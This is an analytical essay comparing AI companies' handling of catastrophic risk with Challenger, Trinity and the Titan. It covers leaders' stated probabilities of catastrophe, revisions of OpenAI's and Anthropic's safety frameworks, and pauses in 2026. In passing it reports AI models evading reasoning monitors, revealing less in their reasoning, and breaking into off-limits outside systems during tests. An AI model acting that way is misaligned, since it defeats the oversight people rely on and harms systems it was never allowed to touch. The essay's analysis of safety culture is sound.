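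A separate inquiry, whose results were announced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), blamed Rush more directly. CompositesWorld reported the board's finding that OceanGate had not acted on the 2022 data, done preventive maintenance or stored the Titan properly before the 2023 season. The Jerusalem Post adds that Rush himself set all the monitoring system's alert thresholds, and that the system had no audible alarm because he was completely opposed to one.

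The inquiries seem to disagree about whether OceanGate was ignorant of the danger or disregarded it, but both may be right. The company did not know what the strain data meant because it had tested the hull inadequately, analysed the readings badly and got rid of a senior employee who raised concerns. Rush also kept diving in the submersible, which suggests that he did not expect the hull to fail. Unlike the director in the earlier example, who had an accurate gauge, Rush misread his gauge and had helped to weaken his alarm system.

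Rush was also only partly open about risk. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025), the Coast Guard found that he had misrepresented the Titan as indestructible. Staff disagreed about the safety culture. The operations manager told the NTSB that safety was something Rush "preached a lot", and employees on the last expedition thought the biggest hazard was moving people in small boats. Those who said the company ignored safety issues were mostly talking about the design. A company can evidently hold frequent safety meetings about one kind of hazard while neglecting a far more lethal one.

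Rush could have stopped the dives at any time, and in principle so could the authorities. But the workplace investigator could not recall contacting the Coast Guard about Lochridge's complaint, and the Coast Guard officer responsible for inspections could not recall hearing of it. Rush shared the physical risk with his customers, who signed a waiver that mentioned death. Their agreement to dive in an experimental vessel did not extend to a damaged one, because the company had not worked out that it was damaged.

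Drift helps explain the Titan case, even though Rush chose his general attitude to risk and chose to dismiss Lochridge. Nobody at OceanGate seems to have decided to send people down in a hull with separating layers. The company reached that point after it misinterpreted a bang, stored the submersible poorly over a winter and completed several more dives safely. Rush's attitude made this easier, because someone who already thinks the rules demand too much safety has less reason to keep checking how much safety is left.

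### How far the comparison with AI goes

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are normalizing deviance much as NASA did, but they acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. Their evidence, such as revised safety policies and the departure of safety researchers, would also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. AI companies are also far more aware of their risks than NASA was, and some are among the most prominent public commentators on the danger. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the pressures and the organisational structure stay the same, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Challenger and the Titan give the reply some support, though both cases, like Rasmussen's four accidents, ended in disaster.

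The cases differ most in the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people who would die. Kent recommends judging catastrophic risks by this measure. It can be calculated from the recorded figures for every case here except the Titan, for which Rush gave none. For AI, the table uses the range of 10 to 25 per cent that some company leaders have given and assumes that everyone would die, although not all of those leaders define catastrophe so strictly.

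| Figure on record | Probability | People exposed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, management (per flight) | 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 0.00007 |
| Challenger, engineers (per flight) | 1 in 100 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Trinity, Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | About 2.3 billion | About 7,000 |
| AI leaders, low end | 10 per cent | About 8 billion | 800 million |
| AI leaders, high end | 25 per cent | About 8 billion | 2 billion |

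The AI leaders' figures are between 33,000 and 83,000 times Compton's reported limit, and Kent thinks even that limit was far too lax. He calculates that, to be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards, an activity's risk of global catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations. Judging by Feynman's inquiries, nobody at NASA thought they were accepting anything like a 10 per cent chance of losing the shuttle.

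The figures also differ in kind. Compton's was a limit, the shuttle figures were estimates, and the AI leaders' percentages are personal judgements about a future that depends on what many other people do. Kent shows that even physicists can easily confuse these kinds of figure. When the Brookhaven laboratory was preparing to open a new particle collider in about 2000, one group of scientists calculated upper bounds on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. They wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. A bound is only a maximum, so the real risk could have been zero. A leader who gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe is making a much more alarming claim with less support.

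AI companies also have no equivalent of LA-602. Teller worried about a single reaction, and the physicists could exaggerate its rate and still find it too slow. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave, so an AI leader who wanted to apply Compton's rule would have no calculation to use. In this respect AI is closer to the shuttle, where people had to judge the danger from tests and past flights. But NASA could recover its boosters and measure the rings. Barkett and colleagues point out that failures in AI systems are more diffuse, and that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal for the system. They add that investigators could reconstruct the accidents at NASA and elsewhere and propose reforms, but that a large enough AI failure might leave nobody able to do so.

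## What AI company leaders have said about the chance of catastrophe

The range of 10 to 25 per cent comes from one person, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has given 10 to 20 per cent. Most other leaders in the industry have not given such high estimates. Some acknowledge the danger but will not put a number on it, and others think people worry about it too much. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the risk differently at different times.

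People in the field call such a number a p(doom), meaning someone's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

### The public record

The closest these leaders have come to a joint position is a one-sentence statement from 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, lists two of xAI's co-founders among the signatories, but not Musk. The statement gives no probability, so someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand could have signed it as readily as someone who thought it was one in four.

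Individual remarks vary much more. Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, which a journalist put together, covers remarks made up to 2024, and reporters have recorded many others since.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | Event meant | Time span | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | None | Public remark while co-founding OpenAI |
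| 2016 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "more hysterical" than valid | Fear of an AI takeover | None | Interview |
| January 2023 | Altman | "Lights out for all of us" | His worst case | None | Question-and-answer session |
| 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others | "the risk of extinction from AI" | Extinction | None | Joint statement |
| June 2023 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "not at all worried about AGI showing up" | Arrival of human-level AI | None | *WIRED* interview |
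| October 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "somewhere between 10 to 25%" | Something going "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None | Podcast |
| November 2023 | Altman | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Extinction | None | Interview |
| November 2023 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "so many other things to worry about" | Dangers of AI in general | None | *New Yorker* profile |
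| April 2024 | Zuckerberg | Not "in the ballpark of those types of risks" | Existential risks | Work of the next year | Interview |
| 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | "10-20% chance AI goes bad" | Not defined | None | Summit in Saudi Arabia |
| 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | p(doom) scenarios | None | Lex Fridman's podcast |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Not defined | None | Axios summit in Washington |
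| July 2026 | Altman | "very low" | AI wiping out humanity | None | Reporter's question on Capitol Hill |
| August 2026 | Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | "It's not zero" | Extinction | None | *Fortune* interview |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | As worded | None | Prospectus for its share sale |
| November 2026 | Altman | "we can't get it back" | Humanity losing control of its future | None | Raj Shamani's podcast |

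Neither Amodei nor Musk said how soon the catastrophe might come. Zuckerberg's statement is the only one in the table with a time limit, and his reassurance covered only what the field would be working on in the next year.

Altman's tone has changed the most. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Sources differ slightly on the wording of his better-known remark from that June. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) gives the same wording as Obsolete, while in the Future of Life Institute's version he says that AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world. He added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so he may have been partly joking.

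When senators asked Sam Altman under oath in May 2023 about his worst fears, he did not mention extinction. In a September 2024 essay, the only risk he named was disruption to employment, and in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he refused in July 2026 to give even a range for the probability of extinction, and said that anyone who could must be better than him at statistics or predicting the future.

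He has sounded more worried since then. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that he described two ways AI could go badly wrong. People could cede control to the machines, or a single person, company or country could become far too powerful. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying it "would be very bad" if the companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four.

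Amodei has also wavered, though less. In November 2024 he told an interviewer he had never liked the term p(doom), and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down" the economic progress under way. Ten months later he told Axios he hated the term, but gave a number. Axios' *Amodei on AI* adds that he put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75 per cent.

Pichai called himself an optimist about p(doom). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent catastrophe. At a summit in Paris in 2025, he said the biggest risk could be missing out.

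Leaders at some of the largest AI companies have played down the danger. Zuckerberg argued in 2016 that people had built planes first and made them safe later. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concern "complete B.S." in 2024. Nadella was more careful, saying in February 2023 that runaway AI would be a real problem, so the task was to make sure it never happened.

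The head of the Chinese company DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. Reuters has reported that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is not evidence that he is unworried. The chief executive of Z.ai, another Chinese company, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

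### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X that accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post had more than 110 million views. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quotes his claim that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He also said Anthropic and OpenAI were downplaying how powerful their systems would become.

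Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. The State of AI, a news site, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

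Hubinger's 10 per cent is in some ways a stronger claim than Amodei's 25 per cent, because Hubinger meant the death of every human within ten years, while Amodei meant a wider range of disasters and set no deadline.

But neither Coxon nor Hubinger runs a company. Hubinger wrote "we" about the belief and "I personally" about the number, so his post is better evidence of his own view than of his colleagues' or Amodei's. Like the safety officer in the earlier example, an employee who thinks the risk is too high can argue, or leave as Coxon did, but cannot stop the company.

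### How much the figures can bear

These numbers measure different things, though people often compare them directly. When Amodei gave his range in 2023, he explained that it combined the risks of a fault in the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that the model might provoke, and a society unable to cope. It was not an estimate of extinction or loss of control alone. Journalists have often simplified this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the range as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity. On Amodei's own definition, the expected number of deaths is probably well below the 2 billion that a 25 per cent chance of extinction would imply.

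His later figure is even looser, because a 25 per cent chance of things going very badly and a 75 per cent chance of their going very well leave no room for anything in between. He was presumably giving a live audience a rough sense of the odds, so it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between this answer and his earlier one.

Estimates that cover different time spans are also hard to compare. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent within three decades. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.35 to 0.74 per cent a year. Hubinger's estimate works out at more than 1 per cent a year, although his figure seems no higher than Hinton's. Some press reports also misstated Hubinger's deadline. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade" instead of "the next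 decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, has "by 2030". Even if "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the implied yearly risk more than doubles, to about 2.4 per cent.

Some estimates also depend on what people do next. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the median AI researcher in a survey gave something like a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone "if we keep building it". Pichai is optimistic on the assumption that people will respond to the danger. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is could therefore give very different estimates if only one of them expects governments to step in.

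Even with a clear definition and a deadline, nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Ibrahim similarly describes anything more precise than "not zero" as guessing (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

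The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that an airline passenger's risk can be estimated from a century of flights, whereas no record of AI-caused extinctions exists or could exist. She also describes a late-2022 forecasting exercise with 169 experts and forecasters. In nearly every group, estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ranged from zero to about 75 per cent. The highest group median was 4.75 per cent, less than half the low end of Amodei's range, although his estimate covered a broader event.

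This criticism seems mostly right about the size of the danger. A government should not treat 25 per cent as a measurement. But Altman's "very low" and Huang's lack of concern are no better supported, because nobody can show that the risk is small if it can't be calculated.

The figures are more useful as evidence of what the speakers believe, or at least of what they are willing to say they believe, and for this purpose their accuracy matters less. If Amodei thought his 25 per cent could be ten times too high, he would still be contemplating a risk of 2.5 per cent, more than 8,000 times the limit that Compton reportedly set before Trinity. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a guess may be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Even so, someone who sincerely offers such a number cannot later claim that he never considered the possibility.

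### Whether the warnings are promotion

Many people doubt that the leaders mean these statements. GZERO Media argues that Anthropic and OpenAI gain by making their models sound all-powerful before they sell shares to the public, and that a slower pace would also suit them while they struggle to finance and build data centres. It treats the underlying risks as real but says the leaders exaggerate them, some subconsciously and others strategically. The Los Angeles Times also reports a suspicion that the biggest companies want regulation that makes it harder for new competitors to emerge. TVW cites sceptics who share this worry and quotes LeCun as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

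The main evidence that these leaders were sincere is that some of the warnings came before there was a product to sell. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman wrote his blog post the following February. This evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive, because a founder who will soon need staff and money has something to promote even without a product.

The behaviour of the other large companies is also hard to reconcile with the promotion theory. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all profit when investors think AI is powerful. If talk of extinction helped to sell AI, their leaders would presumably have joined in, but they have mostly tried to reassure people.

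The warnings also did not get louder as OpenAI and Anthropic gained customers. Obsolete observes that Altman began to play down extinction as OpenAI came closer to profitability, and that even Amodei adopted a sunnier tone. This could be the behaviour of a sincere person under commercial pressure, or of a cynic who had used the danger to attract attention and no longer needed it. Altman's softening does not help much in deciding which explanation fits him. Amodei is easier to judge, because he returned to the top of his earlier range in 2025, when his company already had plenty of business to lose.

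Altman urged senators in 2023 to introduce federal licensing and external audits. Days before OpenAI's board briefly removed him that November, he said that current models did not need heavy regulation, and in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". This looks self-interested, but it is an odd way to keep competitors out, because a company seeking protection from rivals would want expensive rules in force soon. Altman mostly wanted rules for models that did not exist yet.

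The State of AI had argued that talk of existential risk was an unusually easy way for Anthropic to stand out from its competitors, until the company had to describe the risks in a legal document that its officers and directors sign. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that the company acknowledged that people within Anthropic share this concern. The prospectus also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives a count of 69,800 words for the risk section, more than four times as many as in Meta's.

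But a long list of risks doesn't prove that the company believes its own warnings. Companies commonly disclose many risks when they sell shares, as an expert on share offerings points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and warning investors now makes it harder for them to complain later. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger so that Anthropic sounds like a normal business.

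The theory that these warnings are promotion explains the timing of some statements better than it explains the beliefs behind them. Amodei probably does think that AI could end in disaster, and his company probably also benefits from seeming to be the one that worries about it. Altman's beliefs are less clear. If some leaders did not believe their own warnings, they misled the public but did not knowingly accept the risk they described.

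### Who openly accepts the risk

Openly stated risk acceptance means publicly acknowledging a substantial chance that one's own activity will cause catastrophe, and continuing for stated reasons despite having an alternative. By this definition, it is much rarer than one would think from the headlines.

Amodei is the clearest example of openly stated risk acceptance. He has given a substantial probability of catastrophe more than once. He and the other founders could also choose to stop building, because according to thezvi they hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders could not force them to continue. They have also given reasons for building AI. Their letter to investors, quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, says Anthropic was founded largely to help the world "realize AI's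 benefits and avoid its dangers". However, Amodei's percentage covers AI as a whole. He has not said how much of the danger comes from Anthropic, and he may believe that the company reduces it.

Musk also fits the definition. He has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and he could stop xAI's work. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, and would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This is about as close to plain acceptance as any leader has come, although wanting to see what happens does not explain why he should help build it.

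Altman has been the clearest about having an alternative. In September 2026 he told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development altogether. He also called a share sale "ill-timed" given the safety concerns, which would be surprising if he were using those concerns to sell shares. But he does not now acknowledge a substantial chance of catastrophe. He met that part of the definition in 2015, if he was serious, but has since described catastrophe as a terrible possibility with very low odds.

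Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board and safety committee that same month, seems to disagree with him. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Hassabis and Ibrahim have acknowledged the risk, but neither has publicly accepted a substantial one. Hassabis has compared AI to nuclear energy and said it could be "terribly destructive", but he has not said how likely he thinks that is. Ibrahim thinks it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk and calls the risk "not zero", which could mean one in ten or one in a billion. Pichai comes closer to accepting a substantial risk. He called the underlying risk "pretty high" and gave a reason to continue developing AI, though he expects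 other people to reduce the risk before it matters.

Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang do not fit the definition, because they have not acknowledged a substantial danger. If the danger is real, they are in much the same position as the managers at Zeebrugge who thought the chief engineer was exaggerating, and the drift models can describe them with little change.

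## Changes in safety commitments, and failures that nobody chose

In 2025 and 2026 the leading AI companies loosened some of their published safety commitments, mostly openly. Their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, also got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Nobody at the companies had intended this, and in the best-known case OpenAI did not notice for a week. These incidents look more like drift than the policy changes do, although how a company interprets its own policy may connect the two.

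Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to drift whatever their leaders say about the danger. They describe four mechanisms that recur in accidents such as Challenger. Under production pressure, an organisation treats safety work as friction, until the people who ask for caution have to prove their case. False assurance from prior success leads people to take each uneventful release as evidence that the next one will be safe. Structural secrecy, which Vaughan found at NASA, keeps the findings of safety teams from the people who decide on releases. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, which Barkett and colleagues think is perhaps the most advanced of the four in AI, because the companies write, test and enforce the limits on their own behaviour.

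They concede that the companies are unusually aware of the risks and may be learning, so they suggest a test. If a company is learning, its policies should change after new safety information, and its capability thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, its policies should change after competitive events, become more permissive and make more allowance for what rivals do.

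The timing part of this test is weak because a rival has nearly always done something recently. Suppose major releases came at random, once a fortnight on average. If a company revised its policy on any given day, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that a release had occurred in the previous two weeks. A new model is also often both a competitive event and a source of safety information. The direction of a change and the reasons for it therefore seem more informative than its date.

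### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Frontier AI companies set out their commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies specifying the model capabilities that require particular safeguards or a halt to development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Eight of the twelve policies included conditions for halting development.

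| Step | Before | After | Stated reason | What rivals had just done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revised framework, April 2025 | Persuasion is one of the tracked risks | Persuasion handled elsewhere; safeguards may fall if a rival releases a dangerous system without them | Stronger models, more frequent releases, more experience, more companies at the frontier | Anthropic and Meta had published new or updated frameworks |
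| OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Same wording, but applied only to models that can also act alone for long periods | The wording was ambiguous | Rivals were challenging its lead in coding |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if the safeguards are not ready | Delay only while Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead" | Pressure to understate capabilities; rivals "blazing ahead" | OpenAI and Google had released stronger models that month |
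| OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Halt further development" of a Critical model until safeguards are specified | Partial pause, then release two days after the Critical rating | New safeguards were sufficient | Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause |

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. Its replacement, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was stricter in some respects. It made AI self-improvement a separate risk category and covered harm from a misaligned model as well as from a malicious user. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better than the old one, but so vague about how well the safeguards had to work that it "isn't much of a commitment".

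The revision also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another company releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and does not name a release that prompted it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected at the time. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

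By the test Barkett and colleagues propose, the clause on rivals counts toward normalization and the new risk category counts toward learning, so one revision can evidently involve both. The clause may matter less than its critics feared, because OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, and it did not rely on the clause in its posts about Astra.

Ten months later, OpenAI made a less visible change without rewording its framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. Fortune (2026) described the model as part of an effort to regain OpenAI's lead in AI coding. For models at this level, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. *AI companies are testing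 the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) presents the group's side of the dispute. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

The wording was slightly ambiguous, though two outside commentators concluded otherwise. The framework mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the danger but not where it states the requirement. However, OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour when it had a model ready to release, and no independent body could have ruled on it first. Gallagher describes a similar case at xAI, which said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, saying the rule did not apply to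 a coding model. These readings are closer than the formal revisions to what Vaughan described at NASA, because the standard stays in place while the company requires less of itself under it.

Anthropic made the most explicit change. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise in February 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic now says it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

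Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

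Karnofsky's reason is hard to classify as either learning or normalization. He worried that people would misjudge the risks because the consequences of an honest assessment were too hard to accept, which is close to what a drift theorist would fear. Dropping the pledge makes it easier to assess the risks honestly, but it also means that the assessment has fewer consequences. An outsider can reasonably think that Anthropic identified a real problem and chose the solution that suited the company.

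In either case, Anthropic knew it was replacing its old standard and published the replacement, whereas the booster engineers at NASA believed they were still applying theirs. Gallagher quotes two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Staff who have only worked under version 3.0 may come to regard it as normal, but that would happen after the change.

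### The release of Astra

The 2025 framework describes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, was Critical. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI was still planning the revision of its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical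 and judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first limiting the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

This probably complied with the framework's wording. The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company published a list of stricter controls on the same day as the warning, so on that reading the halt could have ended within hours. But the framework also required the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, and OpenAI's own leaders decided whether they did.

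The evidence that OpenAI published about Astra is mixed. In a test based on the July break-in at another company, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. But OpenAI monitors its models partly by having software check the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less in this reasoning than Sol did, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. So this monitoring became less reliable just as the model became more dangerous. Unlike OceanGate, OpenAI noticed the problem and published it, but it still released the model.

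The slowdown in August followed new safety information, which suggests learning. It also went against what OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, was doing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares. The release is harder to judge. NASA's managers waived a requirement that they knew the shuttle's boosters did not meet, while OpenAI claimed to have met its own. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know what result would have led OpenAI to withhold the release.

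The best-known outside assessment of these changes, by the Future of Life Institute, is more critical. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

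The institute is a campaigning body, and its seven reviewers included several prominent researchers who share its concern about AI. They relied mostly on public documents, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. The grades are therefore best treated as the opinion of informed critics. The finding about pause commitments is stronger, because anyone can compare the documents. However, OpenAI's 2025 text still contains a halt clause, so "weakened" describes its commitment better than "eliminated".

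### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work several times in the second half of 2026, which would be unexpected if they were simply drifting.

| Began | Company | What it stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Until it had added safeguards | Failures that its existing tests had missed |
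| After the July break-in | OpenAI | A type of training for models it meant to release | Two weeks | The break-in and early evidence about Astra |
| By mid-August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this type | Until 28 August | The same |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model | Six weeks | Precaution |
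| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date announced | Safety measures had to keep up |

The July case is an early example of a company stopping because of what it had learned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company withdrew access to the model because limited internal use had revealed new types of failure, and that it used those failures to design new tests.

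The August measures went further. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the work had caused great cost and delays to its research. The September pause followed another incident. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises an essay in which OpenAI said that this pause, too, had a real competitive cost, and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

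These decisions followed new safety information and made OpenAI's practice stricter, so on the proposed test they are clear cases of learning. OpenAI may also have had other motives. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. But if OpenAI paused to keep its safety staff, it was still responding to pressure that moved it away from the safety boundary.

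Anthropic's delay fits the test less well. On 30 November its chief executive announced that the company would begin early training of its next model in January instead of November. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that he said the decision was unrelated to any known or suspected incident, and that he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

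So no specific piece of safety information came just before the delay, and no competitive event explains it. The delay was a costly step toward caution, taken 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when its managers presumably wanted to please their new investors. Normalization does not predict this. Anthropic also still had commitments under version 3.0. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of its February goals almost three months early, by developing a better way to find holes in its protections against biological weapons misuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned a policy on the pace of development.

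Even so, the pauses were short, and neither company intended to stop for good. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the industry had to slow down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replied that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks acceptable. In thezvi's view, Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests.

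Rasmussen thought that a safety campaign protects the margin only while it keeps up the pressure. By this standard, OpenAI's most important change may be its new monitoring requirement, because it has no end date. Since the summer, OpenAI has required monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is a steady counter-gradient, but it is also a large and visible expense, and managers under cost pressure will be tempted to trim it after a quiet year. Reducing the monitoring without evidence that it is unnecessary would be a better sign of drift than most changes of wording in OpenAI's framework.

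### The incidents during tests and training

Between July and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported cases in which models being tested did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models reached the internet and broke into outside systems. Tahiti Infos reported that there had been no significant consequences so far.

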